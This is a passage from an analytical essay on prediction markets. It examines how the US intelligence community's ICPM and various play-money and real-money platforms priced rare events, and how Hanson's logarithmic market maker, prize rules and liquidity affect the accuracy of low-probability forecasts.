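Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, and the market's prices were generally too high. Four of the 35 events priced near 30% happened, as did four of the 15 priced near 70%. If the prices had been accurate, about ten events in each group would have happened. Both gaps are statistically significant.

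The market's ranking of events was much better. Events priced above 40% happened 42% of the time, and those priced below 40% happened 7% of the time. With the same split, the figures for the reports were 25% and 10%. The market would have been a real help to an official deciding which of these troubles to prepare for first.

The probabilities themselves would have been much less useful to an official. If every forecast is set at the middle of its group, the market's Brier score is about 0.14, only slightly better than the roughly 0.15 from answering 18% to all 99 questions. Nobody could have known in advance that 18% was the right figure, but a constant forecast is still a low bar. The market improved its score by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, but overestimating their probabilities erased nearly all of that gain.

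Absolute error, the study's headline measure, gives the best score to a forecast of 0% when an event is unlikely. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected error of 0.0198, while a forecast of 0% has an expected error of 0.01. A forecaster who said 0% every time in the study would have had an average error of about 0.18, far better than the market's 0.302. Stastny and Lehner also calculated Brier scores, which don't have this fault, and the market still beat the reports. But an organisation running a pool on disasters should not adopt absolute error just because it is easy to explain.

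At Google, by contrast, unlikely outcomes were slightly underpriced. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation for the overpricing but suspected that their questions were unusually hard. It may also have arisen because the questions came from passages in which analysts warned about something, and most things people warn about don't happen by a given date. A pool on accidents would probably draw its questions from warnings too, so its prices could be too high for the same reason. Optimism about one's own projects, as seen at Google, would push prices down, and neither record shows which effect would be larger.

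The first row matters most for rare events. One of its 33 events happened, a rate of 3%, but by the usual 95% standard that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. The group is also four times as wide as Google's lowest one, so it shows even less about the probabilities the market gave the least likely events. Even with narrower groups, 33 questions would be far too few to show whether the market could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

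A pool could be badly wrong about every rare event on its list and hardly change its summary calibration score. Stastny and Lehner used an index that averages the squared gaps between the forecasts and how often the events happened, with zero as the best score. The ICPM scored 0.047, worse than the 0.014 to 0.025 in earlier studies of experts who gave numerical forecasts. About 60% of the ICPM's score comes from the 15 questions priced between 60% and 80%, and about 3% comes from the 33 questions in the lowest-priced group.

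### Did amateurs beat the analysts by 30%?

The ICPM is best known for a contest it supposedly lost. Between 2010 and 2015, IARPA also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, in which research teams competed to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It recruited thousands of volunteers from the public and called the most accurate ones "superforecasters."

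The Long Now Foundation (2015), summarising a talk by Tetlock, wrote that the best amateurs were doing 30% better than professional intelligence officers with access to classified information. This widely repeated claim first became public in a column by David Ignatius, when fewer than a fifth of the questions in the later published comparison had closed.

Seth Goldstein and colleagues made that comparison on 139 questions from the third year of the competition. They averaged each method's daily Brier scores on each question, then averaged the results across questions. The ICPM scored about 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method about 0.15, which is 35% lower. These scores can't be compared with those from Stastny and Lehner's study, which used different questions.

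The gap was real, but the popular account misstates who was competing. The winning method combined poll answers from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters, and nobody tested the superforecasters alone against the market. More importantly, the two sides combined opinions differently. The Good Judgment Project used a formula that gave more weight to people with good records, while the analysts traded on a market that seems to have had little activity on many questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, notes that the project also ran a market for its amateurs, which did about as well as the analysts' market.

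That fairer comparison suggests that much of the 35% came from the formula. This is consistent with the controlled trial in which well-run polls beat a market made up of similar people. Polling the analysts and applying the same formula might have closed much of the gap, but nobody has tried it.

It is still surprising that the amateurs tied with the analysts, since only the analysts could read secret files. They may have tied because IARPA had put the same questions to the public, so the questions had to be about events that outsiders could follow in the news. Public information was probably enough to answer most of them. Inside knowledge could still help with a question such as whether a particular laboratory will have an accident, where outsiders may know almost nothing.

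The winning formula would also need care on rare events. Formulas of this type usually push the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, because each person knows only part of the evidence and the average tends to be too cautious. One simple version squares the odds, which turns 30% into about 16% and 1% into 0.01%. The first change would have improved many of the ICPM's prices in the table above. The second cuts the estimated chance of a disaster a hundredfold, which is a very large step to base on a formula's success with 139 ordinary questions.

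### Why analysts ignored the market

The ICPM had a larger and better-informed membership than most corporate pools, but it had almost no effect on what the agencies wrote. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took over putting the forecasts to use but later handed the job back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency should not be running a finished system. The market closed when its funding ran out in 2020.

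To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022, and compared the answers with five possible explanations. An interview could count towards more than one:

| Obstacle | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of career incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers not interested in probabilities | 56% |
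| Little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| Difficult to use | 8% |
| Hard to see how the forecasts were made | 8% |

These percentages are rough, so the interviewees' comments are more useful than the exact ranking. The researchers found most of the interviewees through their own contacts in forecasting, and their main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage. They inferred the obstacles from the answers, counting an explanation if any of the three thought it applied.

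Several of the obstacles concerned careers. A market gives a junior analyst's trade the same standing as a senior analyst's, which upsets the usual hierarchy. One interviewee thought that middle managers would dislike a system that recorded their mistakes. Another admitted that he had never known the market was valuable and had assumed its users "did not have an actual job." The rules for documenting sources also made a market price awkward to cite.

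Other interviewees thought that the numbers didn't matter. One said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. She may be right about many of them, but how much to spend on protection against a disaster does depend on its probability, and the ICPM's record is least informative for these decisions. A forecast of 1% also rarely requires action, so a busy official can ignore it for years without appearing to have made a mistake.

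Most of those who complained about lack of interest thought that one powerful supporter could fix it, for example by asking for the crowd's forecast in the President's Daily Brief. Sixty percent of interviewees wanted to go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, while others expected such a rule to produce box-ticking. Neither side addressed what an analyst should do with a forecast of 0.5%, where it is hard for later events to show whether the crowd or a dissenting analyst was right.

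### What replaced it, and the British version

In 2021, soon after the ICPM closed, the National Intelligence Council announced a successor, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risks). A research laboratory at the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs opened its first platform to the public in February 2022, with questions on artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. As of June 2022, the organisers planned to open two more platforms that year for staff in civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Ciocca and colleagues advised the government to use polls instead of a market and to run classified and unclassified versions. Current and former officials they interviewed gave an average 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

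In January 2026, the Atlas Institute argued that intelligence agencies should treat public prediction markets as one more source of openly available information, but not as the basis for any major decision.

Britain chose a poll from the start when its government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. Members include civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. The site ranks them by accuracy but gives no prizes. Ciocca and colleagues report that by April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November 2021 the number of forecasts had reached 19,000. The platform was still running in June 2022.

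Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States and praise its accuracy, but they give no scores. Their figures show that it attracted people from across the government, as the ICPM did among intelligence staff. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) mentions questions on covid rates, Arctic sea ice and whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Forecasters can learn from a steady supply of results on the first two. The Taiwan question is much closer to a rare catastrophe, and they learn very little from its results.

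## Do markets without real money predict worse?

Google, Ford, Koch and the US intelligence agencies had their staff trade points, so we can't tell from their records whether cash would have made the prices more accurate. Many economists would expect cash to help, because people who stand to lose money have a reason to get things right. Since 2003, researchers have tested this by comparing play-money markets with real-money ones.

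### What money is supposed to do

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) sets out both sides. A market has to get people to reveal what they really think, give them a reason to look for information, and combine their opinions into one price. Real money should help most with the search for information, because traders can profit from what they find. Traders will probably also bet more when they are more confident.

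Rich traders can move a real-money price further than poor ones, and people get rich for many reasons besides being good at forecasting. In a play-money pool, nobody can buy or inherit points, so the best forecasters should gradually gain the most influence.

On ordinary questions this can happen quickly. Suppose a contract trades at 0.50 and one member correctly puts the chance at 60%. She follows the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximizes a balance's long-run growth, and stakes a fifth of her points. Her balance rises by 20% if the event happens and falls by 20% if it doesn't. After 100 such questions she will typically have about 7.5 times her starting balance. A member who knows no more than the price has no reason to bet.

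On rare events, the same process can favour people who bet that nothing will happen because they underestimate the risk. Suppose 100 contracts trade one after another at the correct price of 0.01, and one member thinks the true chance is only 0.1%. Under the Kelly criterion, he stakes 90% of his points against each event and gains about 0.9% every time nothing happens. If none of the 100 events happens, which has a 37% chance, he ends up with about 2.5 times his starting balance. He loses 90% of his points the first time an event does happen.

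The argument for play money also assumes that bad forecasters lose influence, but whether they do depends on the rules. NewsFutures, a play-money site, gave more points to anyone whose balance fell too low. Google gave all traders an equal balance each quarter, regardless of their record.

Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, tested whether play-money prices become more accurate as good forecasters accumulate a larger share of the points. They studied the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where players trade on films' box office takings. Across 568 films released between 1999 and 2002, the average error was 0.37 in the first year, 0.30 in the second, 0.33 in the third and 0.36 in the last. The researchers suspect that an influx of inexperienced players cancelled out any improvement, since the site grew from 350,000 registered traders in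 1999 to more than a million by 2003. A closed pool with stable membership might do better, but in this study, the most direct test of the theory, accuracy showed no lasting gain.

### A tie on American football

The first head-to-head test began as a bet between Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran NewsFutures, and the economist Justin Wolfers, who believed that forecasting required real money. Servan-Schreiber recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that each staked a good bottle of wine on the result.

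One study compared NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, on 208 National Football League games between September and December 2003. A program recorded the last price on each site before noon on the day of the game, and the traders didn't know about the study. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures. On TradeSports, the average game attracted $7,530 in trades.

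| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average absolute error | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Average log score | -0.631 | -0.631 |

The researchers also entered both markets' prices in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. At the end of the season, NewsFutures ranked sixth and TradeSports eighth. Football games are hard to predict, though, and both markets' log scores were only a little better than the -0.693 that someone would have gotten by giving every team a 50% chance.

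The two markets' prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so neither could be much more accurate than the other. A trader who bought on TradeSports whenever the NewsFutures price was higher, and sold when it was lower, would have earned 4.8%. Trading on NewsFutures by the same rule, using TradeSports prices, would have earned 8%. Since both strategies made a profit, the best estimate probably lay between the two prices.

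Servan-Schreiber and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into the tie, because newspapers and television already cover football teams in detail and fans follow them for pleasure, so traders didn't need money as a reason to look for information. The study was therefore a good test of how well the two markets combined opinions, but not of whether money makes people do research. Research matters much more for a question about an accident at a bank or a laboratory, where somebody has to find out whether the backup system works.

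### Share prices, films and politics

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets predicted better than play-money markets outside team sports. According to Gruca and colleagues, the two were about equally accurate on baseball, basketball and hockey. Real-money markets were significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and were also better on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics.

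Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that play-money traders can copy bookmakers' odds on team sports but have less to copy on other subjects, and that people who know about those subjects trade where they can profit. Their study provides the strongest evidence for real money in a setting that resembles a company's private questions. Its result for the Dow may have a simpler cause, though. The chance that an index will end the day higher depends on how it has moved so far that day, and traders with money at stake may just have updated their bids faster.

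Rosenbloom and Notz also thought that play-money sites suffer because losing traders stay, whereas people who keep losing real money eventually run out of it. The opposing argument is that play money accumulates with good forecasters. Both arguments are about how fast bad traders lose influence, which an organisation can control through its rules on topping up balances.

Gruca and colleagues found no advantage for real money in forecasting film takings. They compared the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange with the Iowa Electronic Market, a small university-run market that uses real money, on 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. They measured error as the size of the miss divided by the average of the forecast and the actual takings. The average error was 0.41 with real money and 0.31 with play money, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in fifteen. The two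 markets also tended to make the same mistakes, and both had an error of 0.84 on *The Matrix*.

The Iowa market was a weak example of a real-money market. Only people connected to a university could join, which excluded most people in the film industry. In about half the markets all the traders were students, and the organisers had given them $5 or $10 each to trade with. The researchers point out that people may take more risks with money they were given. Companies that pay for their employees' stakes, as Hewlett-Packard did, would face the same problem.

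*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) had the best design. It studied iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract, so differences between platforms couldn't explain the result. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play-money prices were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among contracts on the same events, real-money prices were significantly more accurate. This reversal could happen if the play-money contracts covered easier events overall, and it is a good reason to distrust any comparison between markets that covered different events.

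### Platform comparisons since 2022

In most of the newer comparisons, a platform can look good or bad because of the questions it lists. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) shows that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies by topic and by the time left until settlement. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is on sports, according to Asterisk.

Several platforms forecast much the same questions about the 2022 US midterm elections. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* ranks Metaculus, which runs public prediction polls, first and the polling website FiveThirtyEight second. Manifold, a public play-money market, was about average, and the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt were below average. *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* also ranks Metaculus first, but puts Manifold slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight. These rankings are weak evidence because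 they come from one election, and races in the same election tend to swing together. By one rough estimate, the same result would have to occur 10 to 50 times to be statistically significant.

Metaculus also beat Manifold in *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, which compared them on 64 questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 of the questions. The author works for Metaculus, and the person who ran the bot picked the questions by personal preference. Neither site uses real money, so the gap must have another cause, such as Metaculus's larger number of forecasters or the way it combines their answers.

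In *Calibration City*, the developer wasabipesto matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Kalshi came out ahead by a few per cent, but no platform was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold ranked low even though its community fund had helped pay for the project, which makes the result more credible than most of the other results.

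The strongest recent claim for play money comes from Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*. Hypermind is the play-money market he now runs, so he is reporting on his own platform. Its questions are mostly about elections and geopolitics. He compared its Brier scores with those of Polymarket and Kalshi on a selection of their markets. He then recalculated the real-money scores as if those platforms had asked about the same mix of topics as Hypermind:

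| Platform | Markets | Brier score on its own topics | Brier score on Hypermind's mix of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (play money) | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket (real money) | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi (real money) | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Adjusting for topic removed about 60% of the gap between Hypermind and Kalshi, which shows how much a difference in topics can distort a comparison. The adjustment can't correct for some questions being harder than others within a topic. An election with a clear favourite is much easier to forecast than a close one, and the platforms asked about different events in different years. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that Hypermind is in the same range as the other two, which seems fair.

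In his article on forecasting without money, he reports that Hypermind was on average 16% better than PredictIt and 17% better than Betfair, a large British betting exchange, on four political events of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. But he chose these events because they were surprises, and a market that is always a little less sure of the favourite will look better on surprises and worse on everything else.

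### Do bigger stakes help?

PredictIt uses real money but limits each trader to $850 per contract, so it can show whether small stakes produce worse forecasts than large ones. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. Four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Kalshi supplied the researchers with its trading data.

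These scores all come from a single event. A forecaster who gave Trump a 59% chance throughout would get a Brier score of 0.166, and one who gave him 53% would get 0.219. Trump won, so the higher forecast scored better, but one election is not enough to tell which was closer to the true probability. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that Clinton and Huang analysed more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle and found that PredictIt did better than Kalshi and Polymarket. Clinton and Huang counted how often each platform predicted the outcome better than chance, and critics object that this measure penalises markets for being confident and correct.

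Crane and Strumpf conclude that traders motivated by profit set the price and outweigh people who bet on the result they want. On Kalshi, traders who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home area. On PredictIt in 2016, where a betting cap limited how much profit-motivated traders could outweigh the others, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%.

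Members of a play-money pool can't bring in more money to correct a price they think is too optimistic. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that traders on a play-money platform overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, which resembles Google employees' optimism about their own deadlines. The study has no real-money group, so it can't show that real money would have removed the bias. Still, a pool that asks staff whether their own safety measures will work may get overly optimistic forecasts too.

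### How prizes change what people bet

Play-money markets usually offer prizes, and the rules for awarding them can matter as much as the choice between points and cash. Real-money traders usually want to end up with as much money as possible, but Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that prizes in play-money markets are more likely to depend on rank.

Suppose members of a pool start with 1,000 points each and trade contracts on accidents that each have a 1% chance of happening. A contract costs 0.02 points and pays 1 point if the accident happens. If the organisers award prizes by raffle, with one ticket per point, a member has no reason to buy these contracts. On average she would lose half of what she spent, which would lower her chance of a prize.

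If the only prize goes to the member with the most points, she should buy contracts on all 25 accidents. She can spend 40 points on each accident, which gets her 2,000 contracts if the price doesn't move. If any of the accidents happens, she finishes with at least 2,000 points and probably wins. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, while cautious trading would give her almost no chance of winning. If several members think like this, they will push up the prices of rare events without believing that the events are likely. Koch's publicity for its best traders had little such effect, but few of its contracts were on rare events.

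*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) points out that rewarding only the winner also means ignoring the information in every other forecast. The runner-up may have noticed a danger that the winner missed.

A raffle keeps people honest but gives them little reason to do research. If prizes match Google's, at $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, and everyone starts with 1,000 points, a point is worth 2.5 to 10 cents. The bank engineer's expected gain of about 1.6 points is then worth 4 to 16 cents. She might make that trade because she already has the information, but nobody would spend an afternoon inspecting the backup system for that amount.

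Hypermind divides a few thousand euros a year among its best traders in proportion to their play-money profits, and has paid out €72,000 since 2014. This avoids an all-or-nothing contest for first place. It still favours risk a little, since traders win nothing whether they lose a little or a lot. Servan-Schreiber says the site never tops up anyone's balance, so reckless traders who lose have less influence on later prices.

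### Employers' bans on outside betting

Many insiders no longer have a choice between betting cash and betting points. OpenAI has banned its staff from betting with confidential information, and the Pentagon introduced its own ban in October 2026. Servan-Schreiber also notes suspicions of insider trading on military operations in the public markets.

If employees obey these bans, public prices on an AI company's failures or a military operation will mostly reflect what outsiders know. A closed play-money pool is one of the few places where staff could put their knowledge into a price without profiting from it. An organisation deciding whether to run one should therefore ask whether informed people betting points would predict better than uninformed people betting cash.

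None of the head-to-head tests shows whether play-money markets predict worse when some traders have inside information. Traders on both football sites read the same sports pages, and the real-money film market shut out much of the industry. The contest between intelligence analysts and amateurs came closer to testing this, but neither side traded for real money.

### The missing rare events

Play-money pools are probably almost as accurate as real-money markets on ordinary questions. Real money did better in some of the matched comparisons, especially on subjects with less public information, but the differences were often small enough that a better pool design could make up for them. These results shouldn't be extended to disasters, because the tests included very few unlikely events.

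Most of the football games were competitive, so few prices were near 0% or 100%. A 2001 study of play-money prices by Pennock and colleagues sorted 161 settled contracts into only six price ranges. If the ranges were equally wide, each would cover about 17 percentage points, and forecasts of 1% and 15% would fall in the same range.

The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened in 2003, real-money traders gave the film an 87% chance of making more than $60 million. They gave about a 3% chance to the range that included its eventual takings of $41 million. The play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecast was much closer. But 3% events should happen occasionally, and a single case can't show whether play-money markets predict them better.

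Hypermind's record is more detailed, since Servan-Schreiber grouped its prices into ranges one percentage point wide. The average gap between the price and how often the events happened was about 1.5 points, with more weight on ranges that had more trades. That error is small for a forecast of 40%, but for a forecast of 1% it could mean that the true chance was 2.5% or almost zero. The average also covers every price from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show how large the error was for the lowest-priced contracts.

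A test on rare events would have to be much larger than any of these. Suppose each accident in a set has a 1% chance of happening, a real-money market prices them correctly, and a play-money market puts them at 0.5%. After 208 independent questions, the number in the football study, the log scores would on average favour the real-money market by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,500 such questions.

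## What do few traders and low liquidity do to the price of a rare event?

A closed pool seldom has many members trading on any one question. Koch's markets averaged nine trades each, and a contract on an accident that will probably never happen is likely to attract fewer. When liquidity, the amount people can trade without moving the price far, is low, the price can depend as much on the trading rules as on what the members know. This effect is worst at very low prices.

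### Why an order book stalls

An exchange without a market maker keeps an order book, which lists members' offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and a trade happens only when someone accepts an offer. Suppose the bank ran its outage contract this way, and the best offer to buy was 0.005 and the best offer to sell was 0.06. Asterisk notes that people usually take the midpoint, here 3.25%, as the market's probability. But nobody has agreed to trade at 0.0325, and the selling price is twelve times the buying price. A gap of the same size would hardly matter on a question priced near 50%.

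*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains why order books fail when there are few traders. Traders have to want the same contract at about the same time, and an offer that waits a long time for a partner is risky because news may arrive in the meantime. If a member offers outage contracts at 0.02 on Friday and the payment system starts to fail on Saturday, the engineer on duty can buy them all before the member hears about it. People who understand this will ask for a high price or make no offer. In Hanson's extreme case, one person has information about a question and everyone else knows they have none. Nobody will trade with her, so the price never reflects what she knows.

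The second reason is that one trader's gain is another's loss, so sensible people who care only about winning should wonder why anyone wants to take the other side. Real markets survive because many people trade for fun or overrate their own judgement. Google's market had enough of these people to average more than 260 trades per question, but a small pool on accidents might not attract enough of them.

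### How Hanson's market maker works

Hanson's solution starts from the log score. Suppose an organisation pays one expert b × ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to whatever happened and b is a constant. This rewards her for being honest, and she needs nobody to bet against. The scheme becomes difficult when several experts give different answers.

Hanson lets them take turns. There is always a current forecast, and anyone may replace it. The person who does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. If she raises the probability of an outage from p to p′, then after settlement she gets

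- b × ln(p′/p) if the outage happened, which is a gain
- b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it did not, which is a loss.

The payments to successive members cancel out, leaving only the difference between the last forecast and the first. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the organisation therefore pays no more for a hundred forecasts than for one. He also proves that this arrangement is equivalent to a program that buys and sells contracts.

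To see why, suppose a question has n possible outcomes and the program has sold q₁ contracts on the first, q₂ on the second, and so on. Define the cost function

C = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A member who buys contracts pays the increase in C. The price of one more contract on outcome i is the rate at which C rises with qᵢ, which works out as

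pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)).

The prices always add up to 1, as probabilities should. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives b × ln(pᵢ) = qᵢ − C. So when a member's trade changes the price, the change in b × ln(pᵢ) is the number of contracts she received on outcome i minus the points she paid. That is her profit if outcome i happens, and it equals the difference between the two log scores.

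The same equation gives the program's maximum loss. Before any trades, every q is zero, so C = b × ln(n). If outcome i happens, the program pays out qᵢ points and has collected C − b × ln(n), so it loses b × ln(pᵢ) + b × ln(n). Since pᵢ is at most 1, ln(pᵢ) is at most zero, and the loss is at most b × ln(n). With b = 100, that limit is about 69 points for a question with two outcomes and 161 for one with five.

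Sensible people take part because the program's losses let members win as a group. In a play-money pool, this subsidy costs the organisation nothing, since it can create as many points as it likes.

### Choosing b and the starting price

The constant b sets the liquidity. With b = 100, a member must buy about 41 contracts for 22 points to move a price from 50% to 60%. With b = 10, the same move takes only 4 contracts and 2 points, and she could push the price from 50% to 99% for 39 points, so one careless member could wreck the forecast. With b = 1,000, the move to 60% costs 223 points, so a member with a balance of 1,000 points could afford to correct only four prices. To choose b, the organisers have to guess beforehand how many people will trade, how much they will stake and how often they will be right.

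The sponsor also has to choose a starting price. If a rare event starts at even odds, the first member to arrive can sell the contract down from 50% to 1% and almost certainly make 68 points. She earns them by being quick, since everyone already knew that an outage was unlikely. Hanson advises the sponsor to start at its own best estimate, which minimises the expected subsidy. If the bank starts at 1% and that estimate is right, its expected loss is at most 5.6 points.

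But the price will then be the bank's own guess until somebody trades. Suppose b = 100 and members with a balance of 1,000 points don't bother to trade for an expected gain of less than 1 point. If the price starts at 50%, anyone who believes the chance is below 43% or above 57% will trade. If it starts at 1%, nobody who believes the chance is between 0.01% and 2.7% will trade.

An untouched price of 1% is therefore weak evidence about whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, but better evidence against much higher figures. A member who believed 5% could stake 4 points and expect to double them, so if attentive members leave the price at 1%, probably none of them believes 5%. The organisers should also publish the number of trades, because the price alone doesn't show how many people have checked it.

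### What it costs to correct a small probability

The next table gives three trades with b = 100. In each one the trader is right about the true chance and moves the price all the way to it.

| Price she finds | True chance | Points at risk | Most she can win | Expected gain | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 22 | 18 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 230 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 99.9% |
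| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 230 | 1.4 | 1% |

In the second row the price is ten times too high. To correct it she has to deposit 230 points, because Hanson's rules require a deposit equal to the largest possible loss. Her expected gain is 0.3% of that deposit, compared with 9% in the first row. With 1,000 points she can correct four such contracts at once, for a total expected gain of 2.7 points. The same balance would cover 44 trades like the first row's, with an expected gain of about 90 points. Good forecasters will therefore use their points elsewhere, especially if an accident contract locks up the deposit for years.

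Changing b doesn't help, because the deposit and the expected gain are both proportional to it. If the organisers gave each member 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the deposit would be trivial, but so would the gain, and any member could push any price wherever she liked.

Pushing a low price up takes far fewer points than pushing it back down. Doubling the price from 1% to 2% takes 1 point. If 1% was right, moving it back requires a deposit of 69 points for an expected gain of 0.3, so the error will probably stay. Larger errors don't last as long. Somebody who stakes 10 points as a joke can move the price from 1% to just over 10%, but reversing this has an expected gain of 7.6 points on a deposit of 234, which is worth a few seconds' work. Traders in a thin market should therefore correct a price that is ten percentage points too high, but they may well leave one that is two or three times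 the true chance.

Few traders and low liquidity also make the price less reliable as an alarm. A rise from 0.1% to 1% might mean that an engineer has seen a failed test, or that someone with no new information bet a spare point. The organisers can only tell by finding out who traded and asking why.

A price that is too low has the opposite problem (third row of the table). The trader risks less than 1 point and her expected gain is larger than her stake, but she loses the bet 99 times out of 100. If a pool asks about 20 such accidents a quarter and she corrects every price, she loses 18 points in the 82% of quarters without an accident and gains at least 210 points in the rest. She gains 28 points a quarter on average, but has a 45% chance of losing in all four quarters of a year.

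A quarterly ranking will therefore usually put her below a colleague who wrongly sold four contracts from 1% down to 0.1%, since he gains 3.6 points in 96% of quarters. If the organisers reset balances each quarter, as Google did, an accident that proves her right improves her rank for only that quarter. She has more reason to keep trading in a pool that awards raffle tickets, because tickets reward average gains.

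The market maker's formula tends to leave rare events overpriced, because correcting overpricing takes more play money than correcting underpricing. Quarterly rankings have the opposite effect by discouraging people from correcting underpricing. The corporate record does not show which effect is stronger, because few of its contracts were on events that were rare from the start.

### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

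The evidence that busier markets forecast better than thin ones is mixed. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the finance professor Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project) studied TradeSports, the real-money exchange from the football comparison. His program recorded prices and offers about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He analyzed only the contracts on single-day events, such as a baseball game or that day's close of the Dow Jones index, and measured liquidity by the gap between buying and selling prices, the size of the offers and the volume traded.

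The liquid contracts were no better calibrated than the illiquid ones. Both showed longshot bias, the overpricing of unlikely outcomes, and in five of six comparisons the bias was larger in the more liquid half. Prices in liquid markets also tended to stay closer to 50%, so they gave less information about who would win. Paul Tetlock worried that causation might run the other way, since traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news. He therefore looked at changes in a contract's liquidity that came from activity in unrelated events, such as a busy day in basketball for a baseball contract. More liquidity still went with less informative prices, and the link was statistically significant in four of six tests.

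His explanation is about traders who leave offers standing. Offers that others accepted while news was arriving lost money on average, so they may have slowed the price's response. These traders also tended to buy cheap contracts and sell expensive ones, which would keep longshots overpriced. The member who left his outage contracts on sale over the weekend made the same mistake of leaving offers standing.

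The study is weaker evidence about small internal pools than its title suggests. Paul Tetlock dropped observations with less than $100 traded, less than $100 on offer or a gap of more than 10 points between buying and selling prices, because he thought such prices meant little. Many internal markets would produce prices like these. His lowest price group also ran from 0 to 20%, so it doesn't isolate rare events. Tetlock does see a case for adding liquidity. *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (Tetlock and Hahn, 2007) shows in a theoretical model that a decision maker who needs the information should subsidise trading in an illiquid market.

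Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second market, analysed public markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026 for Asterisk. He removed sports, cryptocurrency prices and other subjects he thought useless for decisions, which left 6,797 markets. Among the roughly one quarter that lasted at least 90 days, markets with higher volume tended to be more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship among the shorter ones. He suggests that the high-volume markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract less informed traders, or that a few people may be betting large sums. The result for longer markets is more relevant to a company's pool, because most contracts on its accidents would last more than 90 days.

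Schwarz also describes the weekly COVID-19 markets that Kalshi ran from 2021, which averaged only $8,000 in trades. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases did pass 35,000. Schwarz takes this as a sign of thin trading, but traders with more money might not have known about Omicron either.

*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a former Kalshi market maker, argues that accuracy improves with liquidity only up to a point. In its sample of 149 sets of contracts on US inflation figures, on which people traded between 7 and more than 11 million contracts, volume explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. In mid-2024, when trading had collapsed, perhaps five or ten skilled people were still keeping the price close to the eventual figure.

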